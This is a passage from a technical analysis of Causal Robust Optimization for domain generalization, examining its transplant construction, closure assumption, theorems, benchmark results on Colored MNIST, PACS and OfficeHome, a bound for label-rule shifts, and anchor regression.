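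When a common cause is hidden, the source data often narrow the answer to a range rather than a single value. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls an average partially transportable when the source data restrict it to an interval narrower than [0, 1] that is valid for every compatible target. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, need only the upper end of the interval, because the highest possible risk is the worst case.

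The method of Jalaldoust and colleagues starts from a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ between domains. It then searches all the causal models that fit both the diagram and the source data for the one in which a given predictor has the highest target risk. If the observed variables have finitely many values, a hidden variable matters only through how each observed variable responds to its causes. For example, a yes-or-no label with one yes-or-no cause has four possible responses: always yes, always no, copy the cause, or reverse it. The search therefore needs only the joint probabilities of such responses, and Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting bound on target risk is tight. For images, they replace the lists of responses with neural networks.

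One of their simulated examples shows that the best worst-case predictor need not use the label's direct causes. A variable Z copies the label 90% of the time and copies another variable, W, the rest of the time. The mechanism behind W can change between domains, while the one behind Z stays fixed. A predictor based on the direct causes is wrong 20% of the time in every domain. Predicting the value of Z was wrong 3% to 5% of the time in the three simulated domains, and it can never be wrong more than 10% of the time, because it fails only when Z copies W. The result from *Invariant Risk Minimization* that favoured direct causes relied on the assumption that interventions could change everything except the label's own mechanism, so they could also change the mechanism behind Z.

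The same paper introduced the first version of CRO. That version's main practical limit is that someone has to draw the diagram, and nobody knows how to draw one for the pixels of a photograph. The newer version replaces the diagram with assumptions about a network's features.

### Two maps on one frozen representation

The newer CRO begins with a representation φ that turns each picture into d numbers, w = φ(x), and stays frozen from then on. The hidden cause has r possible values. Both maps are simple functions of the features:

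abduction map in domain s: softmax(A_sᵀ w)  
deduction map: sigmoid(Dᵀ w)

A_s and D are tables of weights with d rows and r columns, one column for each value of the hidden cause. Multiplying either table by the features gives r scores. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add to 1. Sigmoid turns each score z separately into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the probability of the label under that value of the hidden cause. Each domain has its own A_s, including the unseen target, whose table is A_⋆, but all domains share D.

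Source data show what the two maps should predict together, but they don't show A_s or D. r is also a guess, because nobody knows how many values the hidden cause has. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tried 4, 8 and 16 on the image benchmarks.

### Transplants

A transplant moves a picture's features from domain s to where a picture with the same hidden-cause probabilities and the same label probabilities would be in domain s′. It multiplies the features by

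T = I + L(A_s − A_s′)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and L is a further table with d rows and r columns. L has to satisfy two conditions:

A_sᵀL = I for every domain s, including the target  
DᵀL = 0

By the first condition, moving the features along a column of L raises one abduction score and leaves the others alone. By the second, such a move never affects the deduction scores. Two lines of algebra show that T then does its job:

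A_s′ᵀTw = A_s′ᵀw + (A_s′ᵀL)(A_s − A_s′)ᵀw = A_s′ᵀw + (A_s − A_s′)ᵀw = A_sᵀw  
DᵀTw = Dᵀw + (DᵀL)(A_s − A_s′)ᵀw = Dᵀw

So the new domain's abduction map gives the moved features the same scores that the old domain's map gave the original features. The deduction scores don't change either, so the prediction stays the same.

In an example with three features and two hidden causes, the abduction scores for photographs are the first two features, w₁ and w₂. For sketches, they are w₁ − 1.39w₃ and w₂. The deduction scores are 2.20w₃ and −1.39w₃ in both domains. The columns of L are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which satisfy both conditions. Moving a photograph into the sketch domain then adds 1.39w₃ to its first feature.

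| Picture | Features | P(u₁ given x) | Label probability under u₁ and u₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (1.39, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Sketch with the same features | (1.39, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Sketch at the transplanted features | (2.78, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.76 |

If the third feature is 1 for every picture, one score differs by a constant between the two domains. Bayes' rule gives this difference when the first cause is less common among sketches and each cause still produces the same pictures.

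The conditions on L also mean that domains can differ only in the weights on features outside the directions that L covers. Here, the first two features have the same effect on the abduction scores in both domains, and only the weight on the third feature changes.

A suitable L exists whenever the columns of all the A tables and D are linearly independent, which requires at least (K + 2)r features for K training domains. Three training domains with r = 8 require at least 40 features, far fewer than the 2,048 of a ResNet-50. The exact condition is weaker, so three features are enough in the example.

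### From transplants to plausible targets

Many combinations of A_s, D and L reproduce the same source predictions. Each combination, together with a choice of A_⋆, describes one possible target. The plausible target set contains all such targets that meet the other assumptions.

To turn a candidate into data, CRO transplants the features of the source pictures into the target and labels them with a target classifier g. A search procedure, which the paper calls the adversary, adjusts g, the A tables and L to maximize

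risk of the current predictor − λ₁ × fit − λ₂ × closure

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the two penalties count.

The fit term is the cross-entropy loss of g on the transplanted source pictures with their original labels. A transplant shouldn't change a picture's label probability, so g should still give the photograph in the table a probability of about 0.76 after it is transplanted. Without this term, the adversary could make any predictor fail by reversing every label. With several training domains, one g has to fit all of them, so photographs and paintings that land in the same place must also have matching labels.

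For each pair of training domains, the closure term finds the transplanted picture that is farthest from any real picture in the other domain, then adds up these distances. Without this term, the adversary could map photographs to combinations of features that no sketch has.

A target can be hard to predict even when each example keeps its label probability, because a predictor with no information about the shift applies the old rule to features that have moved. Suppose the weight on the third feature in the first abduction score is 0 for photographs and +2.78 in the target. The photograph from the table then moves to (−1.39, 0, 1). The rule for photographs gives a label probability of 0.34 there, but the true probability is still 0.76, so a predictor that follows the old rule picks the less likely label.

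The algorithm can't check closure for A_⋆ because it has no pictures from the target. It penalizes large values in L and the A tables. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe this penalty as a way to stabilize the search, but it probably also limits how extreme the invented targets can become.

### The game between learner and adversary

CRO first trains a network by ERM on the pooled source data and freezes its features. A final layer on top of them, the learner, is the only part of the predictor that changes afterwards. Each round then has four steps:

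1. With the learner fixed, the adversary searches for a plausible target on which the learner's risk is as high as possible.
2. CRO adds this target to a growing collection.
3. The learner trains again to minimize its largest risk over the whole collection.
4. CRO records that largest risk, M, and stops if M has changed by no more than a tolerance ε since the previous round.

The single-input example from the start of this section illustrates the rounds. ERM predicts 0.76. The adversary picks the target with q = 0.2, and the learner moves its prediction to 0.2, which gives M = 0.50. At that prediction the worst target is q = 0.9, with a loss of 1.47. To handle both targets, the learner moves to 0.5, and M rises to 0.69. No target has a loss above 0.69 at that prediction, so the third round leaves M unchanged and the game ends. If the learner trained only on the newest target, its prediction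 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.9 forever.

In this example, if the target turns out to be the same as the source, the cautious prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which is higher than the 0.55 for the ERM prediction of 0.76.

Jalaldoust and colleagues observed a similar sequence on Colored MNIST with the first version of CRO, whose diagram allowed only the choice of colour to change. The first target that the adversary found linked green almost perfectly to one label, so the learner relied on colour. The second target reversed the link. A classifier trained on both had to use the shape of the digit, and its worst-case error was about 0.25, the best possible when 25% of the labels are flipped. On their own worst targets, ERM's error was about 0.95 and invariant risk minimization's was about 0.65. Those two methods didn't have the diagram, so the comparison is better evidence for the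 value of knowing what can change than for the merits of the algorithms.

The procedure resembles the cutting-plane method, an older technique that also solves a problem for a few scenarios, finds the one where the solution performs worst, adds it and solves again. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of worst-case methods, such algorithms often get close to the optimum in very few rounds, although each added scenario makes the next problem larger. CRO is similarly quick. Almost all runs on the Colored MNIST domain with reversed colours took three to six rounds.

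CRO can evaluate an existing predictor without changing it if the learner's step is left out. The adversary then estimates how badly that predictor could do in a plausible target.

### What Theorem 3.7 promises

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove in Theorem 3.7 that, under five assumptions, CRO stops after finitely many rounds for every tolerance ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the worst-case risk of its predictor over the plausible target set approaches the lowest that any allowed predictor can achieve. The theorem also requires unlimited source data and searches that always find the best solution.

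| Assumption | In plain words | What data on inputs and labels can show |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded labels | In every domain, a hidden cause influences the input and may also influence the label directly | Nothing, because any joint distribution fits this structure |
| Finite support | There are two labels and finitely many possible inputs | The task itself settles this |
| Invariant deduction | Some grouping of the hidden causes has the same deduction map in every domain | Nothing conclusive without records of the hidden cause |
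| Linear maps | The scores in both maps are weighted sums of the frozen features | Only whether the two maps together fit the source predictions |
| Closure | A suitable L exists, and every transplant of a real picture's features matches a real picture in the other domain | How nearly the training domains satisfy it for a chosen L, but nothing about the target |

The theorem as stated does not cover PACS or OfficeHome, because both have more than two classes. It can probably be extended to more classes by replacing the sigmoid in the deduction map with a softmax.

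A good fit on the source data is weak evidence for the linear form. If one of the features is constant, D can give scores of +5 and −5 to every input, which makes the label probabilities about 0.993 and 0.007. The hidden cause is then almost identical to the label, and, as noted earlier, a hidden cause that equals the label always has a stable deduction map. Linear maps allow this near-copy, so keeping the plausible target set small depends largely on closure.

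Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe closure as the key assumption. They say nobody can verify it for the target, because CRO has no target inputs to compare with the transplants. They also analyse a relaxed version in which transplants may differ from real pictures by a small distance.

The requirement of perfect searches also matters, because an adversary that misses the worst target makes a predictor look safer than it is. In the earlier example with Z and W, the search by Jalaldoust and colleagues found a worst-case error of about 0.05 for predicting Z. But their assumptions allow a target in which W almost always differs from the label, where the error is close to 0.10.

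The stopping rule is a weaker point in the theorem because it can end CRO too early. Suppose there are three possible targets, each consisting of a single picture that appears in no other target and has only one possible label. The learner masters the first picture in round one and the first two in round two. M is zero both times, so CRO stops, although the learner may be wrong about the third picture. A smaller ε doesn't prevent this. The first version of CRO does, by stopping only when the adversary's newest target is barely harder for the learner than the targets already in the collection. With that rule, the guarantee seems sound.

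### Closure when domains share their inputs

Exact closure also conflicts with the assumption of finitely many inputs if two domains contain the same inputs. For example, the transplant in the table adds 1.39 to the first feature. If the same pictures can occur in both domains, a picture at (1.39, 0, 1) in the first domain requires one at (2.78, 0, 1) in the second. That picture also occurs in the first domain, so it requires another at (4.17, 0, 1), and so on without end. Closure can hold on a finite set of pictures only if the transplant moves nothing, which means that the two domains have the same abduction map and there is no shift to protect against.

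The same argument holds for any number of features, because repeating a transplant moves the features by the same amount each time. Closure therefore makes most sense for domains such as photographs and sketches, whose pictures don't overlap. Closure doesn't hold exactly for Colored MNIST if any digit can appear in either colour in every domain, as the construction implies. Theorem 3.7 therefore doesn't strictly explain CRO's measured accuracy of 76.0% with reversed colours.

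### The moral-questions check

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim built the artificial moral panels described earlier to see whether the assumptions can all hold at once in practice. The 680 dilemmas come from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, in which Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) put them to 28 language models and found that most were uncertain about such ambiguous cases. The ambiguity is useful because a moral profile can change the answer only if the question leaves room for disagreement.

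Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, generated the panels' answers. In each panel, one position on each of the three moral axes had a probability of 80%, and the other two had 10% each. About half of a panel's answers therefore come from a single profile, while each of the eight rarest profiles accounts for only about 14 of the 14,000 answers on average. The panels differed only in this mix. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used RoBERTa, an older language model, to turn each question into 768 numbers, which served as the features.

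They first compared predictions from the two fitted maps with an ordinary logistic regression from question to answer.

| Panel | Accuracy with the two maps (%) | Accuracy with direct regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatist | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Idealist | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| Centrist | 70.8 | 76.1 |

The maps came within about five points of the direct regression in every panel. This is a weak test of the linear form, because with 768 features and only 680 different questions, weighted sums of the features can generally produce any pattern of scores.

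Next they checked that the abduction maps differ between panels by measuring the angles between the sets of directions the maps use, where 0° means a shared direction and 90° an unrelated one. The median angle was about 66° with both 2,000 and 14,000 answers per panel, so they interpreted it as a real difference between the panels. An angle this large is surprising, because when only the mix of profiles changes, Bayes' rule shifts each profile's score by the same amount for every question, so the true maps should share nearly all their directions. The large angles may come from how the regressions were fitted, especially since many different sets of weights fit 680 questions equally well.

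The deduction maps agreed almost perfectly across panels for profiles with enough data. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim then looked for a table L that meets the two transplant conditions. DᵀL was almost exactly zero, but A_sᵀL differed from the identity matrix by about 1 for each A_s, which is the error one would get by losing one of the 27 profiles completely. They trace this error to a single rare profile with six answers.

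The search was less successful at achieving closure. Exact closure would make the closure term zero, but the term was 998 when it had no weight in the search and still 377 at the highest weight tested. Giving closure more weight also raised the error in A_sᵀL slightly, from 1.06 to 1.19.

Closure cannot hold exactly in these data, although Jalaldoust and Bareinboim say they constructed the data so that the assumptions hold by design. All three panels draw on the same finite library of questions, and every profile occurs in every panel, so the same questions can appear in each. But the abduction maps differ because the mix of profiles differs, which makes exact closure impossible. An artificial test of all five assumptions would need panels that answer different questions.

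## How does that predictor behave when the label rule also shifts?

Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) trains a predictor for targets that share the training domains' deduction map. If that map changes too, the real target may lie outside the plausible target set, and the guarantee then no longer applies. All worst-case methods have this limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an overview of methods that guard against every distribution near the training data, bounds the true risk by the worst-case risk, provided the set of nearby distributions contains the true one.

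In the earlier example with a single input, the predictor's loss can exceed its worst-case bound when the target is outside the set. The label has probability 0.9 under the hidden cause u₁ and 0.2 under u₂, and ERM predicts 0.76. Suppose the assumptions limit the label probability in the target to between 0.6 and 0.9. The worst-case prediction is then 0.6, and its loss is at most 0.67 for any target in that range. Now suppose the label rule changes and the label probability under u₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.55. If u₁ has probability 4/7, the label has probability 4/7 × 0.55 + 3/7 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the loss is 0.75.

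| True label probability | In the plausible range? | Loss of ERM prediction (0.76) | Loss of worst-case prediction (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | No | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.97 | 0.75 |

In the bottom row the guarantee fails, but the cautious prediction still has a lower loss than ERM. When the label probability falls by 0.1, the loss of a prediction p rises by 0.1 × log(p/(1 − p)). This increase is smaller for more cautious predictions: 0.12 for a prediction of 0.76, 0.04 for 0.6 and zero for 0.5. In the top row the rule has changed in the other direction, and the cautious prediction has a higher loss than ERM because it guards against a target that did not occur. Accuracy is the same for both predictions in every row, because both give the same label the higher probability.

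The target can stay in the set even when the label rule shifts. For example, if the label probability under u₁ falls to 0.8 and u₁ has probability 0.9, the label's overall probability is 0.74, which is within the range. Risk depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the guarantee covers any target whose joint distribution is in the set, whatever mechanism produced it.

One could widen the set until it contains the real target, but Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, warn that widening a set to make up for a wrong model leads to overly conservative decisions. In the example, a range from 0.4 to 0.9 would make 0.5 the best prediction. Its loss is 0.69 whatever the true probability, which is 0.30 more than ERM's if that probability is 0.9.

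### Theorem 3.10 relaxes closure only

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim do prove a result about an assumption that holds only roughly, but the assumption is closure. Their relaxed version lets the features of a transplanted picture lie up to a distance ε from those of a real one. If V₀ is the minimax value (the lowest achievable worst-case risk) under exact closure and V_ε the value under relaxed closure, Theorem 3.10 states that

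0 ≤ V_ε − V₀ ≤ (L_h/δ) × ε

Here L_h is the most the predicted probability can change per unit of distance between features, and δ is the lowest probability the predictor may give any label. If L_h is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the worst-case loss rises by at most 0.2.

The theorem still assumes that the deduction map is exactly invariant, and so does the paper's bound for finite samples, which adds an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Since ε measures distances between features, no value of ε can represent a changed label. A sketch's features can lie exactly where closure requires even when its label differs from the one the old rule predicts.

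Even for closure, the theorem's guarantee is limited. With δ = 0.05, the loss on any example is between 0.05 and 3.0, so a bound above 2.94 is uninformative. For L_h = 0.1, the bound exceeds this value once ε is above about 1.5. In the artificial moral panels, the lowest closure term was 377, or about 63 for each ordered pair of panels. The bound would be informative at that distance only if L_h were below about 0.002.

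The proof also has a gap. It turns each target in the relaxed set into one that satisfies exact closure by moving its pictures by at most ε. But exact closure also applies to pairs of training domains. If a pair violates it, moving the target's pictures can't fix the violation, so there is no plausible target from which to calculate V₀.

### A bound for small changes in the label rule

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give no corresponding bound for a deduction map that is only roughly invariant. The calculation below is not theirs and uses only elementary steps.

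Let P be the true target, and let Q be a plausible target with the same distribution of inputs. At each input x, let d(x) be the total variation distance between their label probabilities, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences over all labels. With two labels, this is simply the difference in the probability of either one. Let d be the average of d(x) over the inputs, and let B be the range of the loss, from its smallest possible value to its largest. For any predictor f,

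R(f; P) − R(f; Q) = E[Σ_y (P(y given X) − Q(y given X)) × ℓ(f(X), y)] ≤ E[B × d(X)] = B × d

The inequality holds because moving some probability from one label to another changes the expected loss by at most B times the amount moved. If f is the worst-case predictor and V is the minimax value, then R(f; Q) is at most V, so

R(f; P) ≤ V + B × d

For classification errors, B is 1, so d = 0.1 costs at most 10 points of accuracy. A shift of this size occurs if, for example, label probabilities change by 0.5 for a fifth of the sketches and not at all for the rest. (CRO minimizes cross-entropy, not the error rate, so for accuracy V should be the predictor's own highest error rate over the plausible set.)

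For cross-entropy, B depends on how close the predictions can get to 0 or 1. If they stay between 0.05 and 0.95, B is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and d = 0.1 raises the loss by at most 0.29 nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. If they can reach 0 or 1, B is infinite and the bound no longer limits the loss.

The bound can be exact. Suppose a classifier always answers A, and A has probability 0.9 in the plausible target but 0.8 in the true one. Its error rate rises from 10% to 20%, an increase of exactly B × d.

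The same argument shows what it would cost to prepare for such changes. Enlarge the plausible set by adding every target that has the same inputs as one of its members and label probabilities that differ from that member's by at most d on average. The original worst-case predictor has a risk of at most V + B × d everywhere in the larger set. The minimax value of that set, V_d, therefore satisfies

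V ≤ V_d ≤ V + B × d

The left side holds because the larger set contains the smaller one. Retraining against the larger set can therefore lower the worst-case risk by at most B × d. In the single-input example, d = 0.1 widens the range from 0.6–0.9 to 0.5–1. This raises the worst-case loss of the old prediction of 0.6 from 0.67 to 0.71. The best prediction for the wider range is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69, so retraining would lower the worst-case loss by only 0.02.

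The argument so far requires a plausible target whose inputs match the real ones. If the inputs differ, we can match each real picture with a nearby plausible one and add L_h/δ times the average distance between them to the bound. Chen and Xia's bound on the error in a new domain also adds terms for the input shift and the rule shift, but it starts from the error in the old domain, while ours starts from the worst-case risk.

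*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) contains a similar result for shifts in the inputs. It assumes that the ratio of new to old input frequencies follows a given ordering. If the ratio departs from that ordering, the worst-case estimate can be too low, but only by an amount that depends on how the departures correlate with the risk. Similarly, when the label rule shifts, the distance d counts every change in label probability, but only changes that make the predictor's answer less likely to be right raise the risk. The actual loss may therefore be far below B × d.

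### CRO's accuracy on three benchmarks

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested CRO on Colored MNIST, PACS and OfficeHome, with three random seeds for each held-out domain. They took the results for 14 other methods, including ERM, from the 2021 DomainBed tables.

| Held-out domain | CRO (%) | ERM (%) | Best of the 14 other methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour agrees in 90% | 72.1 ± 0.7 | 71.7 | 82.0 |
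| Colored MNIST, colour agrees in 80% | 72.4 ± 0.3 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| Colored MNIST, colours reversed | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| PACS, art painting | 82.8 ± 0.5 | 84.7 | 88.3 |
| PACS, cartoon | 81.0 ± 0.7 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| PACS, photo | 97.5 ± 1.1 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| PACS, sketch | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| PACS, average | 84.6 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| OfficeHome, art | 64.8 ± 0.7 | 61.3 | 65.3 |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 54.9 ± 1.2 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
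| OfficeHome, product | 77.9 ± 1.7 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| OfficeHome, real-world photo | 79.4 ± 0.7 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| OfficeHome, average | 69.3 | 66.5 | 68.7 |

CRO is far ahead when colours are reversed, slightly ahead on OfficeHome, and slightly behind ERM on PACS. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim think these differences reflect how well each data set fits their assumptions. They say that on PACS the style of a sketch partly determines its label, so the plausible set covers the real target less well and some of the predictor's caution doesn't help.

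No experiment varied the size of the label-rule shift, so the order of the three benchmarks is the main evidence for this reading. The benchmarks also differ in many other ways, including the number of classes, the type of network and the amount of training.

### Different starting weights

The comparison on PACS and OfficeHome is not like for like because the methods, though all using a ResNet-50 network, started from different weights. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) point out in *ERM++* that DomainBed's ERM used the standard TorchVision weights, which came from an outdated and basic training recipe. CRO started from AugMix weights, which come from training a network to give consistent answers for an image and distorted versions of it.

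That difference could account for CRO's lead on OfficeHome. When Teterwak and colleagues left the AugMix weights out of their improved version of ERM, its accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.6% on OfficeHome and from 89.8% to 88.8% on PACS. CRO leads CORAL, the best of the other methods on OfficeHome, by only 0.6 points. If CORAL gained the same 2.1 points from better weights, it would reach 70.8% and overtake CRO. On PACS, a 1-point gain for ERM would leave CRO about two points behind it instead of one. The gain may differ for other methods.

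The training procedure matters even more. The improved ERM trains for longer and averages the network's parameters over the course of training, but has no special protection against shifts. Even without the AugMix weights, it was 3.3 points ahead of CRO on OfficeHome and 4.2 points ahead on PACS.

Copied results also vary between editions of a benchmark. The 2020 version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study reports 67.5% on OfficeHome for ERM and 69.0% for Mixup, which trains on blends of pictures. The tables that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim copied give 66.5% and 68.1%. Both differences are larger than CRO's lead over CORAL.

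The ERM network that CRO starts from would be a fairer baseline, because it also uses the AugMix weights. Comparing the final predictor with that network would show what the worst-case step adds, but the published tables don't include the network's accuracy.

### Does a label-rule shift explain PACS?

The 0.9-point gap between CRO and ERM on PACS may need no explanation. If the ± figures are standard errors and the results for different domains are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is well within the range of chance. The same is true of CRO's lead over CORAL on OfficeHome, which has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

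Most of the uncertainty on PACS comes from sketches. Saved versions of CRO's predictor with similar errors on the training domains had errors on sketches ranging from about 15% to 30%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, which is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on sketches. If the choice were random and every error rate in that range equally likely, the standard deviation would be about 4 points, close to the reported ±4.2.

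The results across styles don't fit the explanation well either. If silhouettes change their meaning in drawings, CRO should do badly on sketches and perhaps on cartoons. But it has the highest accuracy of all 15 methods on cartoons, and its clearest shortfall is on paintings, where it has the lowest accuracy and is 1.9 points behind ERM, with small standard errors.

CRO does slightly better than ERM when photographs or cartoons are held out, even though sketches are in the training data both times. This counts against the idea that inconsistent labels in the training data explain the result for paintings, where CRO also has to fit one deduction map to training domains that include sketches.

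A label-rule shift would also hurt ERM, which learns from the same training labels. If a silhouette means one thing in the training domains and another in sketches, both methods will tend to get it wrong. The shift can explain why CRO does worse than ERM only if it affects pictures on which the two give different answers. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that CRO does worse because it is cautious, but caution can lower accuracy even when the label rule stays the same.

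CRO's search was also shorter on PACS. The settings allowed three or five rounds between learner and adversary, compared with five or ten on the other two benchmarks, and each round was shorter. A shorter search can miss the worst targets, which leaves the predictor less protected against ordinary appearance shifts.

### Colour in reverse

The result on Colored MNIST is much too large to be due to chance. But the rule that links a digit's shape to its label is the same in every domain, so the result can't show how CRO behaves when that rule changes.

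The 76.0% figure is also one point above the 75% limit for shape alone. Random variation could explain the extra point, but the errors on the training domains suggest another reason.

Many versions of CRO's predictor were wrong on 35% to 42% of pictures from the training domains, but on only 22% to 30% of those with reversed colours. A predictor that used only shape would have about the same error rate in both. Suppose instead that a predictor goes by shape for 80% of pictures and, for the other 20%, gives the opposite of the label that the colour suggests. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training pictures on average and in 10% of the test pictures, so the error rates are

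- training domains: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 85% = 37%
- reversed colours: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%

Both figures are within the observed ranges, which suggests that at least some versions of the predictor use colour in reverse. This helps when the test data also reverse the link between colour and label. In a target where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the same predictor would be wrong on 38% of pictures, compared with 25% for one that uses only shape. If both targets are plausible, it would not have the lowest worst-case error. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim conclude that CRO learned to rely on shape, but this seems only partly true.

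The 10% accuracy of the other methods partly reflects the usual rule for choosing their settings in DomainBed. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose settings by accuracy on the test domain, invariant risk minimization reached 65.2% with reversed colours and ERM reached 30.0%. This isn't a fair way to rank methods, because it needs labels that a real user would not have. But the result shows that some settings of invariant risk minimization largely ignored colour and were not selected under the usual rule.

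CRO still worked under that rule, probably because none of its permitted settings turns the protection off. The penalty in invariant risk minimization, by contrast, can be set as low as 0.1, where the method is close to ERM. CRO can still fail if r, the assumed number of hidden causes, is set too high. With 128 features, its error on reversed colours stayed near 23% when r was 113 or less, but rose to about 90% when r was 128. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim explain that a large r leaves too few directions among the features to represent a stable label rule. The benchmark runs used only r values of 4, 8 and 16.

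### An experiment that varies the label rule

We can check the guarantee without new training by comparing the loss on real sketches with M, the highest risk that CRO recorded in its last round. If the loss is well above M, either the plausible set does not contain the real target or the search missed the set's worst member. If the loss is below M, the comparison gives no evidence that the guarantee failed, and a label-rule shift is not needed to explain the result.

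Colored MNIST would allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can change the colours and the label rule separately. The experimenter could train CRO as usual, along with the ERM network it starts from and a network that sees only grey images. In the test domain, they would move one digit, such as 4, to the other class before flipping labels and adding colours. The probability of label 0 for a 4 would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. Since about a tenth of the images are 4s, d would be about 0.05.

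This change should lower the accuracy of a perfect shape-only predictor from 75% to 70%, the largest loss that the bound allows. A predictor that uses only colour should lose no accuracy, because the colours are added after the new labels. Moving a second digit would double d to 0.1. The experimenter could repeat the test with colours that agree with the label 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, to see whether the loss from the label change depends on the appearance shift. The networks don't need retraining, because training doesn't use the test labels.

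CRO's loss should be compared with the grey network's. If both lose five points, CRO's loss comes only from relying on shape, as any good predictor here must. If CRO loses more, its particular form of caution makes label-rule shifts more harmful. A second version of the experiment would move the 4s in one training domain instead of in the test domain. This would show what happens when CRO has to fit a single deduction map to conflicting labels, which the first version can't test.

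On PACS, only the pictures on which CRO and its ERM starting network disagree can affect the difference in accuracy. Annotators could label these pictures, along with photographs of objects with the same outlines, under one set of instructions. If they gave the sketches their recorded labels but gave the photographs the labels that CRO had predicted for the sketches, this would support the silhouette explanation. If they were unsure about the sketches, lost detail would be the more likely cause.

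## How much change should a predictor be prepared for?

The size of CRO's plausible target set follows from its assumptions and penalties, so a user can't choose it directly. In another family of methods, the user sets the size of the shift as a number. The theory behind these methods mostly concerns linear regression, which is far simpler than recognising sketches, but it lets us calculate exactly how much performance we give up for each amount of protection.

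### A linear model with a bounded shift

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, use a model with two equations:

X = A + η  
Y = β*X + ξ

The distribution of the shift A differs between domains. The coefficient β* and the joint distribution of the input noise η and the label noise ξ are the same in every domain. The two noises can be correlated because a hidden cause may affect both. For example, smoking affects both a patient's current health (X) and later health (Y).

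If we treat ξ as the latent cause, the deduction map is the same in every domain, because the label is always β*x + ξ, but the abduction map varies. In a domain with large shifts, an unusual x probably comes from the shift, so we can infer little about ξ from it. P(Y given X) can therefore differ between domains without any label-rule shift.

Let S be the variance of η, c its covariance with ξ, and σ² the variance of ξ. The user sets a bound M on the average squared shift. (This M has nothing to do with the risk that CRO records in each round.) A predictor that multiplies the input by b then has a worst-case squared error of

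(β* − b)²(S + M) + 2(β* − b)c + σ²

and the best choice is b = β* + c/(S + M). With several inputs, S and M are matrices, c is a vector, and the solution is β* + (M + S)⁻¹c.

The table uses β* = 1, S = 1, c = 0.5 and σ² = 1. It compares the best coefficient for each bound with two fixed ones: 1.5, which is best without any shift, and the invariant coefficient β* = 1.

| Bound M | Best coefficient | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of 1.5 | Worst-case risk of 1 |
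|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.9375 | 1.5 | 1 |

The invariant coefficient has the same risk however large the shift is, but it is never the best choice for a finite bound. It doesn't use the correlation between the two noises, which still helps prediction when shifts are moderate. A predictor prepared for M = 1 has a lower risk than the invariant one until the average squared shift reaches 3, and one prepared for M = 3 does until it reaches 7. In general, the two risks are equal when the average squared shift is S + 2M.

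### Anchor regression and its relatives

In practice, nobody knows β* or c. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by using an observed variable, called the anchor, that marks where the data differ, such as the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. Nothing else in the model may influence the anchor, and it is needed only during training.

Anchor regression splits the prediction error Y − bX into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and the remainder. It then minimizes

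average squared remainder + γ × average squared predictable part

If the anchor is the domain, the predictable part is the average error in each domain. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes predictors that are systematically too high in one domain and too low in another. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches instrumental-variables regression, a standard method for estimating causal effects.

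Suppose two equally large training domains have inputs shifted by +1 and −1. Anchor regression then minimizes exactly the worst-case risk above, with M = γ. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives 1.25, so it is already prepared for shifts as large as those in training. Anchor regression with γ = 3 gives 1.125 and is prepared for an average squared shift three times that in training.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue for a finite γ because real perturbations are rarely arbitrarily large and because exact invariance reduces accuracy on the training data and on moderately shifted data. They also show that if anchor regression and least squares agree, the relation is unconfounded and the coefficients have a causal interpretation. In the example, this would mean c = 0, and every bound would give the same predictor.

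Anchor regression's guarantee holds even when the anchor affects the label directly. For example, one hospital might record every outcome two points higher than another, which is a label-rule shift. Anchor regression protects against a limited shift of this kind, provided that it follows the same pattern as the differences among the training domains and that the coefficients linking the variables stay fixed.

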